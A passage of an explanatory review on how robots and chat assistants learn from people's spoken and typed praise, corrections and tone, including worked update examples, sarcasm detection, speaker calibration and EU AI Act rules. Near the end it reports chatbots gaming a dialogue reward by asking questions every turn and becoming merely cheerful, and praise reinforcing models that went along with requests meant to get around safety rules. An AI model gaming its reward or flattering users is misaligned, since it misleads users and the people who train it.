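The filter made many such mistakes. About 86% of the free explanations it labelled positive or neutral were advice, but only 47% of those it labelled negative were warnings. It did worse when people had been asked for one good action per object. Only four of their 44 sentences were warnings, so a program that labelled every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time. The filter labelled more than half of the 44 as negative, and 84% of those labels were wrong.

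Krening and colleagues found that people often include a reason or a consequence, as one participant did in "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life." This sentence recommends jumping, but sentiment software could misclassify it as disapproval because it mentions losing a life. The software had learned from film reviews, where unpleasant words usually express disapproval. After the researchers added a step to reduce these errors, the filter was about 85% accurate.

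Agents with advice did better than an agent without it, and warnings improved the results further. However, these agents learned from a questionnaire in which people had matched objects to actions, not from the sentences that the filter had sorted. The experiment shows that the advice was useful and that a program can sort much of it correctly, but it doesn't test sorting and learning together.

### Working out what the approval is about

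Jeon and colleagues assumed that a remark was about the robot's last action. The model of Sumers and colleagues distinguishes evaluations, instructions and descriptions. It identifies what a remark refers to and then assigns the remark's sentiment to that.

The researchers collected remarks from 104 pairs of people playing an online game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and +10 points. The other player, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth and then sent the learner a message. Colour determined whether a shape added or subtracted points, and shape determined how many. In one version, pink squares were the most valuable. Each pair played ten levels, which gave 1,040 messages.

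The model describes the teacher's tastes by a list of weights w, one for each feature, such as "pink" or "blue". A second list, f, gives the share of each feature in whatever the remark refers to. If ζ is the sentiment score of the remark, the model assumes that

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

The score ζ is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is the teacher's opinion of the things the remark refers to, f, and whose variance σ² allows for loose wording. The learner knows ζ and f, and infers w from them. What goes into f depends on the form of the remark.

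| Form | Example | Sentiment score | What f describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | the shapes the learner has just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | the shapes in the top left corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | the colour yellow |

The program got the scores from a standard sentiment tool, which rates text from −1 to +1, and multiplied them by 30. It used a classifier trained on 685 labelled remarks to identify the form of each remark, and lists of synonyms to pick out the colours, shapes and corners.

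A small example shows how two remarks combine. Suppose there are only two features, pink and blue, and the learner starts with a weight of 0 and a variance of 25 for each. The noise variance σ² is 0.5. These are the values Sumers and colleagues used. The learner collects one pink and one blue object, and the teacher says "Good job", which scores +17. The remark refers to both objects equally, so f is ½ for both pink and blue.

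The learner expected a score of 0, and the variance of that prediction was ¼ × 25 + ¼ × 25 + 0.5 = 13. The covariance of each weight with the score was ½ × 25 = 12.5. Each weight therefore moves by 12.5/13 of the surprise:

17 × 12.5 / 13 ≈ 16.3

The variance of each weight falls from 25 to about 13.0, and the two weights now have a covariance of about −12.0. The learner is fairly sure that pink and blue average about 16, so if one turns out to be worth less, the other must be worth more.

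The teacher then says "Blue is bad", which scores −16. The learner had expected +16.3 for blue, so the surprise is −32.3, and the variance of the prediction was 13.0 + 0.5 = 13.5. The changes are

blue: −32.3 × 13.0 / 13.5 ≈ −31.1

pink: −32.3 × (−12.0) / 13.5 ≈ +28.8

| | Weight for pink | Weight for blue |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After "Good job" | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| After "Blue is bad" | 45.2 | −14.8 |

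The second remark didn't mention pink, but pink's weight nearly tripled. The remark showed that blue hadn't earned the earlier praise, so the learner attributed more of that praise to pink. A weight of 45 is far too high for a game in which no object is worth more than 10. But the learner uses the weights only to choose between objects, so the error does no harm as long as pink is better than blue.

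In the example, "Good job" taught the learner nothing about which colour the teacher preferred. The variance of the difference between the two weights was 25 + 25 = 50 before the praise and 13.0 + 13.0 + 2 × 12.0 = 50 after it. A hundred more "good job"s for the same pair of objects would not change this. To learn the preference, the learner would have to collect a different mixture and hear what the teacher thought of it, or the teacher would have to name a colour.

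Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The *literal* one works as in the example. The *pragmatic* one adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that a remark with no obvious feeling is positive, so "pink circles" means that pink circles are good. The literal learner scores the same remark as 0 and treats it as strong evidence that pink circles are worth nothing, which reduces its variance from 25 to about 0.5. The second assumption is that teachers mention whatever is worth collecting, so the pragmatic learner lowers the weights of features the teacher left out. This works better for "pink is good" than for "blue is bad", which is no evidence against pink. The third learner is a small neural network trained on the earlier games to predict the weights directly from a message and the objects collected.

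The researchers then paired 148 new people with the three programs. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner reliably beat the literal one and came close to the human learners, who could also learn about the shapes from the running score they saw after each level. The result is weaker evidence of language understanding because the game had only a few colours and shapes, and the researchers could list most of the words for them in advance. The neural network needed no such lists, but it misread negative descriptions such as "blue is bad", which were rare in its training data.

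The pragmatic learner learned most from descriptions. When given random messages of a single form, it scored 58.2 from descriptions, 50.4 from evaluations and 31.7 from instructions. In the games between people, 63% of the levels included an evaluation, 34% a description and 6% an instruction. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first and moved on to praise as the learner improved. By then the learner usually has a fair idea of what the teacher likes, so praise that would have been ambiguous at the start can confirm that idea.

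### Language models as interpreters

The pragmatic learner needed a hand-written rule for each habit of speech. Most of these habits appear in the training text of large language models, so a designer can give a model the remark and a description of the situation and ask what the speaker meant.

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) uses a language model to interpret a teacher's remarks to Vector, a palm-sized robot on wheels that has to fetch a cube and put it down in the right place. If the robot goes left and the teacher says "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!", the language model returns an evaluation of −1 for going left, a correction ("right") and guidance for the next move ("up"). A sentiment analyser would return only one number, probably a negative one.

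The program, called ECLAIR, moves the value of the action the robot took a fixed fraction of the way towards the evaluation, and the value of the corrected action the same fraction of the way towards 1. It then carries out the guidance as the next move. If both values start at 0 and the fraction is one half, the value of going left falls to −0.5, the value of going right rises to 0.5, and the robot goes up. Sophie's teachers had no such way to suggest the next move.

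Twelve people taught the robot by speech with ECLAIR and by pressing "correct" and "wrong" buttons with TAMER, for eight attempts each. The robot succeeded far more often with ECLAIR and was close to expert performance from the first few attempts. People gave ECLAIR more feedback than TAMER at first, but less from the third attempt on, and eventually almost none. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of understanding language, because people using ECLAIR could also tell the robot where to go next, and a button for each direction might have helped TAMER just as much. With ECLAIR, people gave mostly evaluations and guidance, with evaluations slightly more common, and seldom gave corrections. Tarakli and colleagues suggest that the guidance prevented most of the mistakes that would have needed correcting.

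*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) compared a language model with a sentiment score more directly, although its 26 participants typed their remarks. An agent took ten steps across a grid, trying to follow a path that only the person could see. One version used the sentiment score of the whole remark as the reward for every square the agent had visited, while another used a language model to label individual squares as good or bad.

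The overall sentiment of a remark such as "the start is good, but the end is bad" is close to neutral, so the agent learns almost nothing from a single score. The language model can instead mark the first squares as good and the last ones as bad. The agent initially assigns each square a 0.5 probability of being on the path. One good label raises this to 0.75, and one bad label lowers it to 0.25.

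When people had instructions on how to phrase their remarks, the language model version beat both the sentiment version and a version in which people picked the better of two routes. In the early rounds, it even beat an agent that received the correct reward for every square it visited, because a person can write "go above the clock" and teach the agent about a square it has never reached. But participants also wrote different things in the different versions. Those in the sentiment version wrote opinions like "It is terrible", which contain no information about individual squares. Some of the gain therefore came from what people wrote, not only from how the program interpreted it.

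A language model can also report how sure it is. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, used this to combine speech with physical corrections. Suppose a driver pulls a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones and towards a puddle. A program that sees only the movement of the wheel may conclude that the driver likes puddles. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!", one call to a language model identifies cones as the relevant feature. A second call estimates how far the weight for cones should shift, μ, and how confident the model is. For each feature, the program then computes

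new weight = old weight + [v × ΔΦ + μ] / (Λv + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the driver's movement changed the feature, and v is the uncertainty of the verbal estimate. A larger Λ keeps the weight closer to its old value, and Λ is large for features that the remark isn't about. With Λ = 1, a clear remark (v = 0.1) has ten times as much influence as the movement, while a vague "Stay away!" (v = 10) has a tenth as much.

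In a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with the driver's movement alone. Another version used only the language model's estimate, although the model still received a description of the movement. It did about as well as QuickLAP in simulation and with 12 expert users, but significantly worse with 15 non-experts in a driving simulator. The non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any single feature in the program. Their speech was harder to interpret than the researchers' test phrases, and the wheel movement partly made up for that.

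Interpreting a remark also takes time. Abi Nader and colleagues needed about a second to record a remark, one or two more to transcribe it, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each call to the language model. The total was 2.8 to 6 seconds, though they expect smaller models and faster transcription to bring it below a second.

These programs can attach approval only to features a designer has already listed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that lets remarks change the list. When someone tells a robot carrying coffee "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a wooden bowl that no longer matters. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. In a simulated test that needed all three kinds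 of change, FLEX achieved 99% of the possible reward. A language model that rewrote the whole list in a single step achieved 78%, so breaking the interpretation into steps helped.

FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter. If the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", it uses the mention of the laptop but discards "even further", which a sentiment score would keep. It also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for keeping coffee away from electronics but not for an owner's unusual tastes. Bare praise has the same limit. A language model given "good job" after the robot has collected a pink and a blue object can guess which one the speaker liked, but only from what people usually like, not from the remark.

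Some recent systems turn remarks into settings or program changes rather than rewards. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), users with paralysis comment on an assistive robot, and a language model turns their reactions into settings with reasons attached. If a user dislikes having the robot on one side, the program keeps it further away on that side only and records that the user felt uncomfortable. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot that responds to a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top" by rewriting its own program and saving the change for similar tasks. A caregiver or owner can read a written rule and fix it if it doesn't match what the user meant, which is much harder with one number among thousands of reward estimates. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups all learning from natural-language feedback into one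 family of methods, which also includes chat assistants that learn from their users' replies.

A robot may change its behaviour after a remark without using what the remark said. *RoboThink* (2026) tested this by telling robots that their arm was drifting in one direction and then giving them the opposite feedback. One existing control program, Fast-WAM, moved the same way in both cases, so it was reacting to the presence of the text and not to its content. The RoboThink system reversed its movement when the feedback was reversed. Even a robot that understands a correction may fail if it has already started on the wrong task. After three short sequences of movements, one control program completed the corrected task in only 7% of attempts, compared with 91% when it retraced its movements before starting again.

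Corrections can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that an agent treat a correction as a hypothesis until its own observations confirm or contradict it. If an owner tells a robot that the cups are in the left-hand cupboard, the robot can open the door and look. It can't check "I don't like them there" in the same way, because that remark is about the owner's taste.

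## Ambiguous remarks and differences between speakers

When an owner says "oh, great" after her robot drops a glass, a speech recogniser can get both words right and a sentiment analyser will probably still score them as praise. A polite speaker may say "interesting" to compliment a new way of stacking plates or to reject it tactfully, and "fine" is high praise from one person and a complaint from another. An owner may also sound furious about a parking ticket while the robot is putting away the cups. A better transcript would not resolve these ambiguities, so the robot has to use the voice, the situation or what it has learned about the speaker.

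### Sarcasm

Recent tests give conflicting results on whether words or voice reveal sarcasm better. *MuSaG* (2025) introduces a collection of German clips and scores models by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The best scores were 83.3 from transcripts, 67.0 from sound alone and 60.5 from video alone. Sound recordings contain the words as well as the voice, so the models were making poor use of the recordings. Only one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, did better from sound than from transcripts.

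*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports the opposite result for classifiers trained on features that existing models extracted from English and Chinese clips. Sound was the best single source on both collections. Classifiers using large models' features for words and sound together scored about 74 out of 100 on one collection and 70 on the other, and adding video raised the scores to 75 and 73. But when the researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni directly, it did better from transcripts than from sound on one of the collections. This fits Peng and Nuchged's finding that a model can represent tone internally but make little use of it in its answers.

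Sarcasm is probably also harder to recognize from the words alone when a remark is short. A long sarcastic sentence can include an absurd exaggeration that reveals the sarcasm, but the words "oh, great" contain no such clue. High scores on transcripts may therefore be a poor guide to how well a system would interpret the short remarks that people make to robots.

Adding sound helped the models find sarcasm they had missed in the text, but it also produced false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal if most praise is sincere. Suppose an owner makes 400 positively worded remarks, of which 20 are sarcastic, and a detector flags 75% of the sarcastic remarks and 25% of the sincere ones. The detector would flag 15 sarcastic remarks and 95 sincere ones.

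| What the robot does with flagged remarks | Remarks with the wrong sign | Remarks ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them literally | 20 | 0 |
| Reverses them | 100 | 0 |
| Ignores them | 5 | 110 |

Reversing the remarks flagged as sarcastic is five times worse than having no detector. With this detector, reversing helps only if more than a quarter of the owner's positive remarks are sarcastic. Ignoring the flagged remarks is safer, but it discards a quarter of the sincere praise.

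The situation can be more informative than the detector. A robot that can tell it has just broken a glass might start by assuming an 80% chance that any praise is sarcastic. A flag from the same detector raises this to 92%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to 57%. But the robot must already know that breaking a glass is bad, and it needs feedback most in situations where it lacks this kind of knowledge.

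### Politeness, silence and mood

Some remarks are vague because the teacher is unsure. In Austermann and Yamada's Connect Four games, people weren't sure what to praise, so their feedback became sparse and tentative, with remarks like "not really good", "Is this good?" and "good, isn't it". A sentiment analyser would probably score the last two as praise. A robot could instead give less weight to questions and hedged remarks, whether the speaker is being polite or is unsure.

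A speaker's past use of a remark like "interesting" is more useful than its dictionary meaning. Suppose a robot's owner says "interesting" after 6% of the things she likes and 24% of the things she dislikes. If the robot thought there was a 50% chance that she liked its new way of stacking plates, it should lower that estimate to 20% when she says "interesting". The same calculation works for faint praise, such as "fine" from someone who says "lovely" when she is really pleased.

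Silence can also be informative. *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (Austermann, 2010) describes a pilot study in which four people instructed a remote-controlled robot dog to move coloured bricks. When they could give feedback in any way they liked, they responded to 96.4% of its bad actions but only 47.9% of its good ones. If good and bad actions are equally common, there is a 94% chance that an action these people didn't respond to was good. Two of them said they wouldn't want to reward a real robot just for doing its job. The people who taught Sophie to bake, however, mostly gave praise, so a robot can't assume that silence means the same thing from everyone.

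In the same study, Austermann tried to remove the ambiguity by telling people exactly how to give feedback. In one condition, they were to touch the robot's head for praise and its back for criticism, and in another they were to use only signals they had recorded in advance. None of the four complied throughout. Of 92 rewards in these two conditions, 42 followed the instructions, 35 added something extra and 15 used a different signal instead. The restrictions also made people give feedback less often.

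A speaker's mood that has nothing to do with the robot does little harm if it affects the reward for all the robot's actions equally. It can mislead the robot when it coincides with a particular task. If the robot only ever vacuums in the evening, when its owner is tired and irritable, it may learn that she dislikes vacuuming. Vacuuming at different times of day would let it separate her mood from her opinion of the vacuuming.

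### Praising words and a praising tone in dogs

Dogs learn from spoken praise, and an experiment on them is relevant to how a machine might combine wording and tone. In *Neural mechanisms for lexical processing in dogs* (Andics and colleagues, 2016), researchers played speech to dogs in a brain scanner (13 dogs, according to the British Psychological Society's *Brain scan study reveals dogs attend to word meaning, not just intonation*). A trainer had recorded praise such as "good boy" and neutral words such as "however", each in both an enthusiastic and a neutral tone, as described in Science News' *Dog brains divide language tasks much like humans do*.

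The left side of the dogs' brains responded more to the meaningful words, whatever the tone, while a region on the right responded differently to different tones. The main reward regions became more active only when praising words were spoken in a praising tone, not when the dogs heard "good boy" in a flat voice or an enthusiastic "however".

A robot could copy this by giving a positive reward only when words and tone both express approval, and a negative one only when both express disapproval. This would stop it from treating a flat "oh, great" as praise, but it can also slow learning. Suppose the robot reads the sign of the words correctly 90% of the time and the sign of the tone 75% of the time, with independent errors. Using the words alone, it gets the sign wrong for 10% of remarks. Requiring agreement reduces this to 2.5%, but the robot then ignores 30% of remarks. Overall, it needs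 about 17% more remarks to learn equally well. The rule helps when the errors are not independent, as with an owner who is sarcastic every time the robot makes a certain mistake.

The dog experiment only partly supports the rule. It measured brain activity, not learning, and used only praise and neutral speech, so it didn't test how dogs respond when a friendly voice says something harsh. Andics told GBH (2016), a US broadcaster, that the dogs could hear the speaker but not see them. He thinks word meaning and intonation both have to fit when there is no other supporting information. At home, a smile or a pat might make up for a flat voice.

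### Differences between speakers

Requiring praise to sound enthusiastic would also exclude teachers who never sound enthusiastic. People differ in how they signal sarcasm, too. *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of sarcasm recognition, notes that some speakers rely heavily on changes of pitch. A detector that works for them may fail with someone who is sarcastic in a level voice. Kismet's recogniser, trained on the speech of two women, likewise missed most of the milder praise from new speakers.

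Sex and age affect the voice directly. Men's speaking voices average somewhere around 110 to 120 hertz, women's around 200, and young children's are higher still. Kismet's recogniser took low pitch as a sign of prohibition, so it might well have classified a man's warm praise as scolding. Measuring pitch relative to the speaker's own average f₀ largely removes this difference:

semitones = 12 × log₂(f / f₀)

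A rise in pitch from 110 to 165 hertz in a man's voice and a rise from 200 to 300 hertz in a woman's are both seven semitones. Children also differ in what they say. Tarakli (2026), a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, presents the language-model system ECLAIR as a way to interpret their varied spoken feedback.

Illness can remove the cues altogether. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet and monotonous, so a flat "good" from someone who has it may be as heartfelt as another person's shout. A stroke can slur speech so much that the transcript is unreliable too. For these speakers, a robot may have to rely on touch or a button.

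Culture affects which vocal emotions people recognise. Sauter, Eisner and colleagues tested English speakers and the Himba, a people of northern Namibia, in *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (2010). Listeners heard a short story about an emotion and chose which of two wordless sounds matched it. Each group recognised the other's sounds of anger, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and amusement, but the groups did not recognise each other's sounds of achievement, relief and pleasure. If this holds for speech, listeners from another culture may recognise a critical tone more easily than a praising one.

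Gendron, Roberson and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014). When they asked Himba listeners to describe Western sounds in their own words, the listeners did not name the expected emotions, but they could tell whether the sounds were positive or negative. This is fairly good news for a learner, which needs to know whether a remark is positive or negative more than which emotion it expresses. However, both experiments used sounds such as laughs and screams, which are much more distinct than the tone of an ordinary "good". Five-month-olds responded to approving and scolding melodies in several languages, but not in Japanese.

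Speech recognisers also make more errors for some groups than for others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems handled pronunciation, not from unusual vocabulary. At these rates, a recogniser would get both words of a two-word remark right roughly 42% of the time for Black speakers and 66% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved since 2020, but any remaining gap will also affect emotion recognisers that use transcripts.

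Such gaps affect whose wishes a robot learns. Suppose two people share a robot and disagree about where the cups go. The robot reads the sign of one person's remarks correctly 90% of the time and the other's 60% of the time, and every error flips the sign. The average reward is then 0.8 for what the first person wants and 0.2 for what the second wants. The second person would have to comment four times as often to have equal influence.

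### Speaker calibration

A robot can reduce these differences by *speaker calibration*, which means adjusting its interpretation of a voice to the habits of the person speaking. The simplest method expresses each measurement x as a distance from that person's average, in units of how much the person usually varies:

z = (x − mean) / deviation

Here the deviation is the standard deviation of the person's earlier measurements. The table applies this to a 69-decibel remark from each of two people.

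| Speaker | Average loudness | Deviation | z for a 69 dB remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60 dB | 3 dB | +3.0 |
| Loud | 70 dB | 6 dB | −0.2 |

Two remarks can have the same volume even though one is far louder than normal for a quiet speaker and the other is slightly quieter than normal for a loud one. A program with a fixed threshold of 68 decibels would treat them alike.

The robot needs enough speech from each speaker to estimate their average level and deviation. After nine remarks from the loud speaker, the estimated average is typically off by about 2 decibels (6 divided by the square root of 9). The deviation takes longer to estimate, and after 50 remarks it is still typically off by about 10%. Until then the robot can blend a new speaker's average with the average for people in general. Distance from the microphone also affects the level, though not the pitch. In the open, doubling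 the distance lowers the level by about 6 decibels, which is two deviations for the quiet speaker.

Calibration can also hide real annoyance. If an owner is annoyed with the robot nearly all the time, an annoyed voice becomes her average and gets a z-score of about 0. A baseline from her conversations with other people would be better, but the robot would have to listen to those too, which would intrude more on her privacy.

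A robot also cannot tell from z what an unusual voice means. In the grid game of Knierim and colleagues, the relationship between loudness and the quality of the action was reversed for one teacher compared with two others. To learn what a person's loudness means, a robot needs examples of that person's voice labelled with the correct interpretation.

### How a robot can provoke its own examples

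Austermann and Yamada's robot dog, AIBO, gets such examples from the games it pretends to learn, in six steps.

1. The robot makes a move on a board projected onto a screen. A computer sends it the exact state of the game, so it knows whether the move is good. In picture matching it makes fewer deliberate mistakes as time goes on, so that the user believes she is teaching it the game.
2. It signals that it is waiting, for instance by wagging its tail, and records what the user says and does. People gave an average of 3.4 rewards per action while it waited, usually one touch and one to four remarks.
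3. One program matches each remark against the phrases it has already learned, and another describes it as an arbitrary string of speech sounds. If the string fits clearly better, the robot stores a new phrase. Otherwise it uses the remark to refine the closest known one.
4. For tone, the robot measures pitch and energy in overlapping slices of 32 milliseconds. It then sorts the remarks into between two and ten groups with similar averages and ranges.
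5. It classifies touches by length, as under half a second, up to a second, or longer. The short ones were typically slaps and the longer ones strokes.
6. It strengthens the link between each of these cues and approval if the move was good, or disapproval if it was bad, using the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The user must not know what the robot is really learning. Austermann argues that people who knew would slow down, simplify their sentences and repeat themselves, which would give the robot unnatural examples.

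The robot also uses its expectations when deciding which known phrase a remark resembles. If it has just made a good move, it gives each stored phrase a bonus of

0.2 × (link to approval) − 0.8 × (link to disapproval)

After a bad move, the two links swap places. For example, a phrase with a link of 0.5 to approval and 0.1 to disapproval gets a bonus of +0.02 after a good move and −0.38 after a bad one. The robot is therefore less likely to match a scolding remark to a phrase that has so far meant praise, even if the two sound alike. Without this step, accuracy from words alone fell from 83.5% to 77.4%.

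The method learns what a phrase means from how the user uses it rather than from a dictionary, which makes it useful for ambiguous remarks. If a user always says "oh, great" after a wrong move, the robot will link that phrase to disapproval. If she also says it sincerely, the robot will link it to both approval and disapproval, and will have to rely on her tone or touch to tell which she means.

The program's average accuracies hide differences between the ten users, which the last column shows.

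| Signal | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between users |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 83.5% | 8.3 points |
| Tone | 84.3% | 8.6 points |
| Touch | 88.2% | 11.8 points |
| All three | 96.0% | 3.3 points |

Combining the signals mainly made recognition more consistent across users, since those who were hard to read from one signal were often easier to read from another. The combined program recognised about 96% of both approval and disapproval. Even though each error flips the sign of the reward, the gap in reward between good and bad actions would be about 1.84 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.74 for Kismet's familiar speakers when misses count as neutral.

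The recordings also show why a general list of praise words would be inadequate. One user had one phrase for approval and one for disapproval, while another had 30 and 28. Eight of the ten users had the same favourite criticism, *chigau* ("wrong"). Praise varied much more between users, and on average each person shared a favourite phrase with only one other. But six phrases for each purpose covered 89% of what a typical user said, so a robot doesn't need many examples to learn one person's habits.

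These users were all Japanese adults aged 23 to 47 who were familiar with computers, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a child or someone with a speech disorder. The test remarks came from the same sessions as the training remarks, and a user may sound different a month later. Austermann and Yamada saw no difference between feedback in the projected games and in ordinary dog training, but they left open whether this holds for real tasks in general.

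Austermann later extended the method to commands in a projected living room. The screen might show a battery with a question mark to prompt the user to ask about the robot's battery level. The robot can then switch on the television instead and record how the user objects. This version distinguished eight commands, with 16 possible objects and other details, 84.5% of the time.

### Stored voices and the law

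To calibrate, a robot has to know who is speaking and keep a profile of that person. Choosing the wrong profile can turn an ordinary remark into an outburst, as the two speakers above show. The profile itself can be small. The robot can update an average after the nth remark with

new mean = old mean + (x − old mean) / n

and a similar formula updates the deviation, so it can delete each recording at once. Austermann and Yamada's program, by contrast, worked from stored recordings. If a robot also keeps each z with its date and time, it builds up a diary of its owner's moods.

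The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define these as systems meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data, which can include voice recordings. The law firm CMS lists inferring emotions from written text as outside the Act's ban, so a program that scores only typed remarks should fall outside it. A manufacturer probably can't avoid the rules by saying that its robot detects disapproval rather than anger. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, reports that draft guidelines reject calling an "angry emotion" an "angry attitude" for this purpose.

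The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. The ban kept its original date, but the high-risk rules now apply later.

| Rule | What it means | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | no inferring of emotions from biometric data at work or in educational institutions | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency | whoever deploys the system must inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules | requirements for emotion recognition that the Act does not ban | 2 December 2027 |

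The law firm Wiggin explains that the ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a banned system that a call centre uses to track its employees' anger through voice recognition. CMS notes that the ban does not cover tracking the emotions of the centre's customers. A factory robot that learned from the irritation in a worker's voice would probably fall under the ban, as would a classroom robot that learned from a pupil's tone, but the same robot used at home would not.

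The transparency duty requires deployers to notify people no later than their first exposure to the system, even if it analyses the recordings only afterwards. The notice need not give the reason for the analysis, though data protection law may require that separately. A person who uses a robot privately at home is not a deployer under the Act, so this duty does not require her to warn her guests.

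The high-risk rules include requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and the quality of training data. Manufacturers will have to examine their data for bias, which should reveal some of the gaps between groups of speakers. But the amended Act generally exempts systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that date.

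## How language agents learn from users' remarks

People also praise, correct and complain to chat assistants, and the conversation logs record their remarks. *Implicit user feedback* is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users say after a reply, rather than in ratings a company asks them for. A popular assistant's users produce far more of it than one robot's owner could. But they type most of it, so a program usually has only the words to learn from.

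A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far, including the part of the answer already written. The action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. Credit assignment is easier than with a robot in one way, because the user's reply usually concerns the answer just above it. But that answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and the user may object to only three of them.

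### Rewarding a chatbot for cheerful replies

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to use the mood of people's replies as a reward. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots on a website, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot answers, and calculated several rewards from the conversations. To measure sentiment, they used a program that predicted which of 64 emojis would suit the user's reply, and each emoji had a positive or negative weight. They measured laughter by counting how often the user typed "ha". They also rewarded chatbots for drawing long replies, keeping people talking or asking questions.

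The learner had only these recorded conversations, so it could not try a new answer and see how people reacted. An ordinary Q-learner tends to overestimate untested actions in this situation. Here it learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill all 30 tokens it was allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues prevented this by penalising the chatbot for moving away from the language model it started as. Each token earned

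r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

where r is the reward, p is the probability that the original model gave to the token, π is the probability under the new policy, and c, which they set to 2, controls the balance. If the new policy makes a token twice as likely as before, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. The token then has to bring in a reward of at least 1.39 to be worth it.

Ninety people talked to the resulting chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The table shows the total ratings of chatbots that each learned from a single reward.

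| Reward | Total rating (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's replies | 15.4 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 |
| Length of the user's replies | 13.7 |
| Users' up and down votes | 13.0 |
| Users' laughter | 13.0 |

Sentiment did best, ahead of even the votes that people cast on purpose, probably because people seldom voted. Laughter was also very rare. The margins of error were about 1.5 points either way, so most of the differences between rewards are uncertain. More seriously, the chatbots trained on all the rewards together drew more positive reactions than the original language model but did not get better quality ratings. They had become more polite, supportive and cheerful, and the chatbot rewarded for laughter became the most cheerful.

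### Finding feedback in conversation logs

Newer systems usually search conversation logs for messages that react to an answer, label each one as praise or complaint, link it to that answer, and train the model on the result. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines these steps on two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users shared their logs in return for free access to GPT models, which they used for everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M users were mostly trying out and comparing models.

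The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and correcting it, and asking for something missing, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The table shows how many messages contained feedback of any kind.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
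|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Satisfied users often leave or move on to something else, so the longer conversations tend to be ones in which something needed fixing.

These shares probably overstate how common feedback is, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback, and the definition covers almost any request for a change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, report much lower figures for 88,920 WildChat conversations labelled by GPT-4. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. Dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-to-Bench*, used a stricter rule when they turned programming conversations into tests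 for language models. A message counted as feedback only if the user reacted to the answer, and silence never counted as praise. Of the 2,851 requirements in their tests, 256 came from feedback and the rest from users' instructions.

Finding the feedback automatically is also hard. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A message wrongly flagged as a complaint counts against an answer the user didn't object to. Some messages also fit more than one label. In "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", the user praises the answer and also points out that it is incomplete.

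Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read examples and saw users praising models for going along with requests the models should have refused. On LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around a model's safety rules. A program that reinforces praised answers would reinforce these too. In WildChat, however, praise also tended to follow clear and demanding requests, where it may well have been deserved.

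### Training on the content of a complaint

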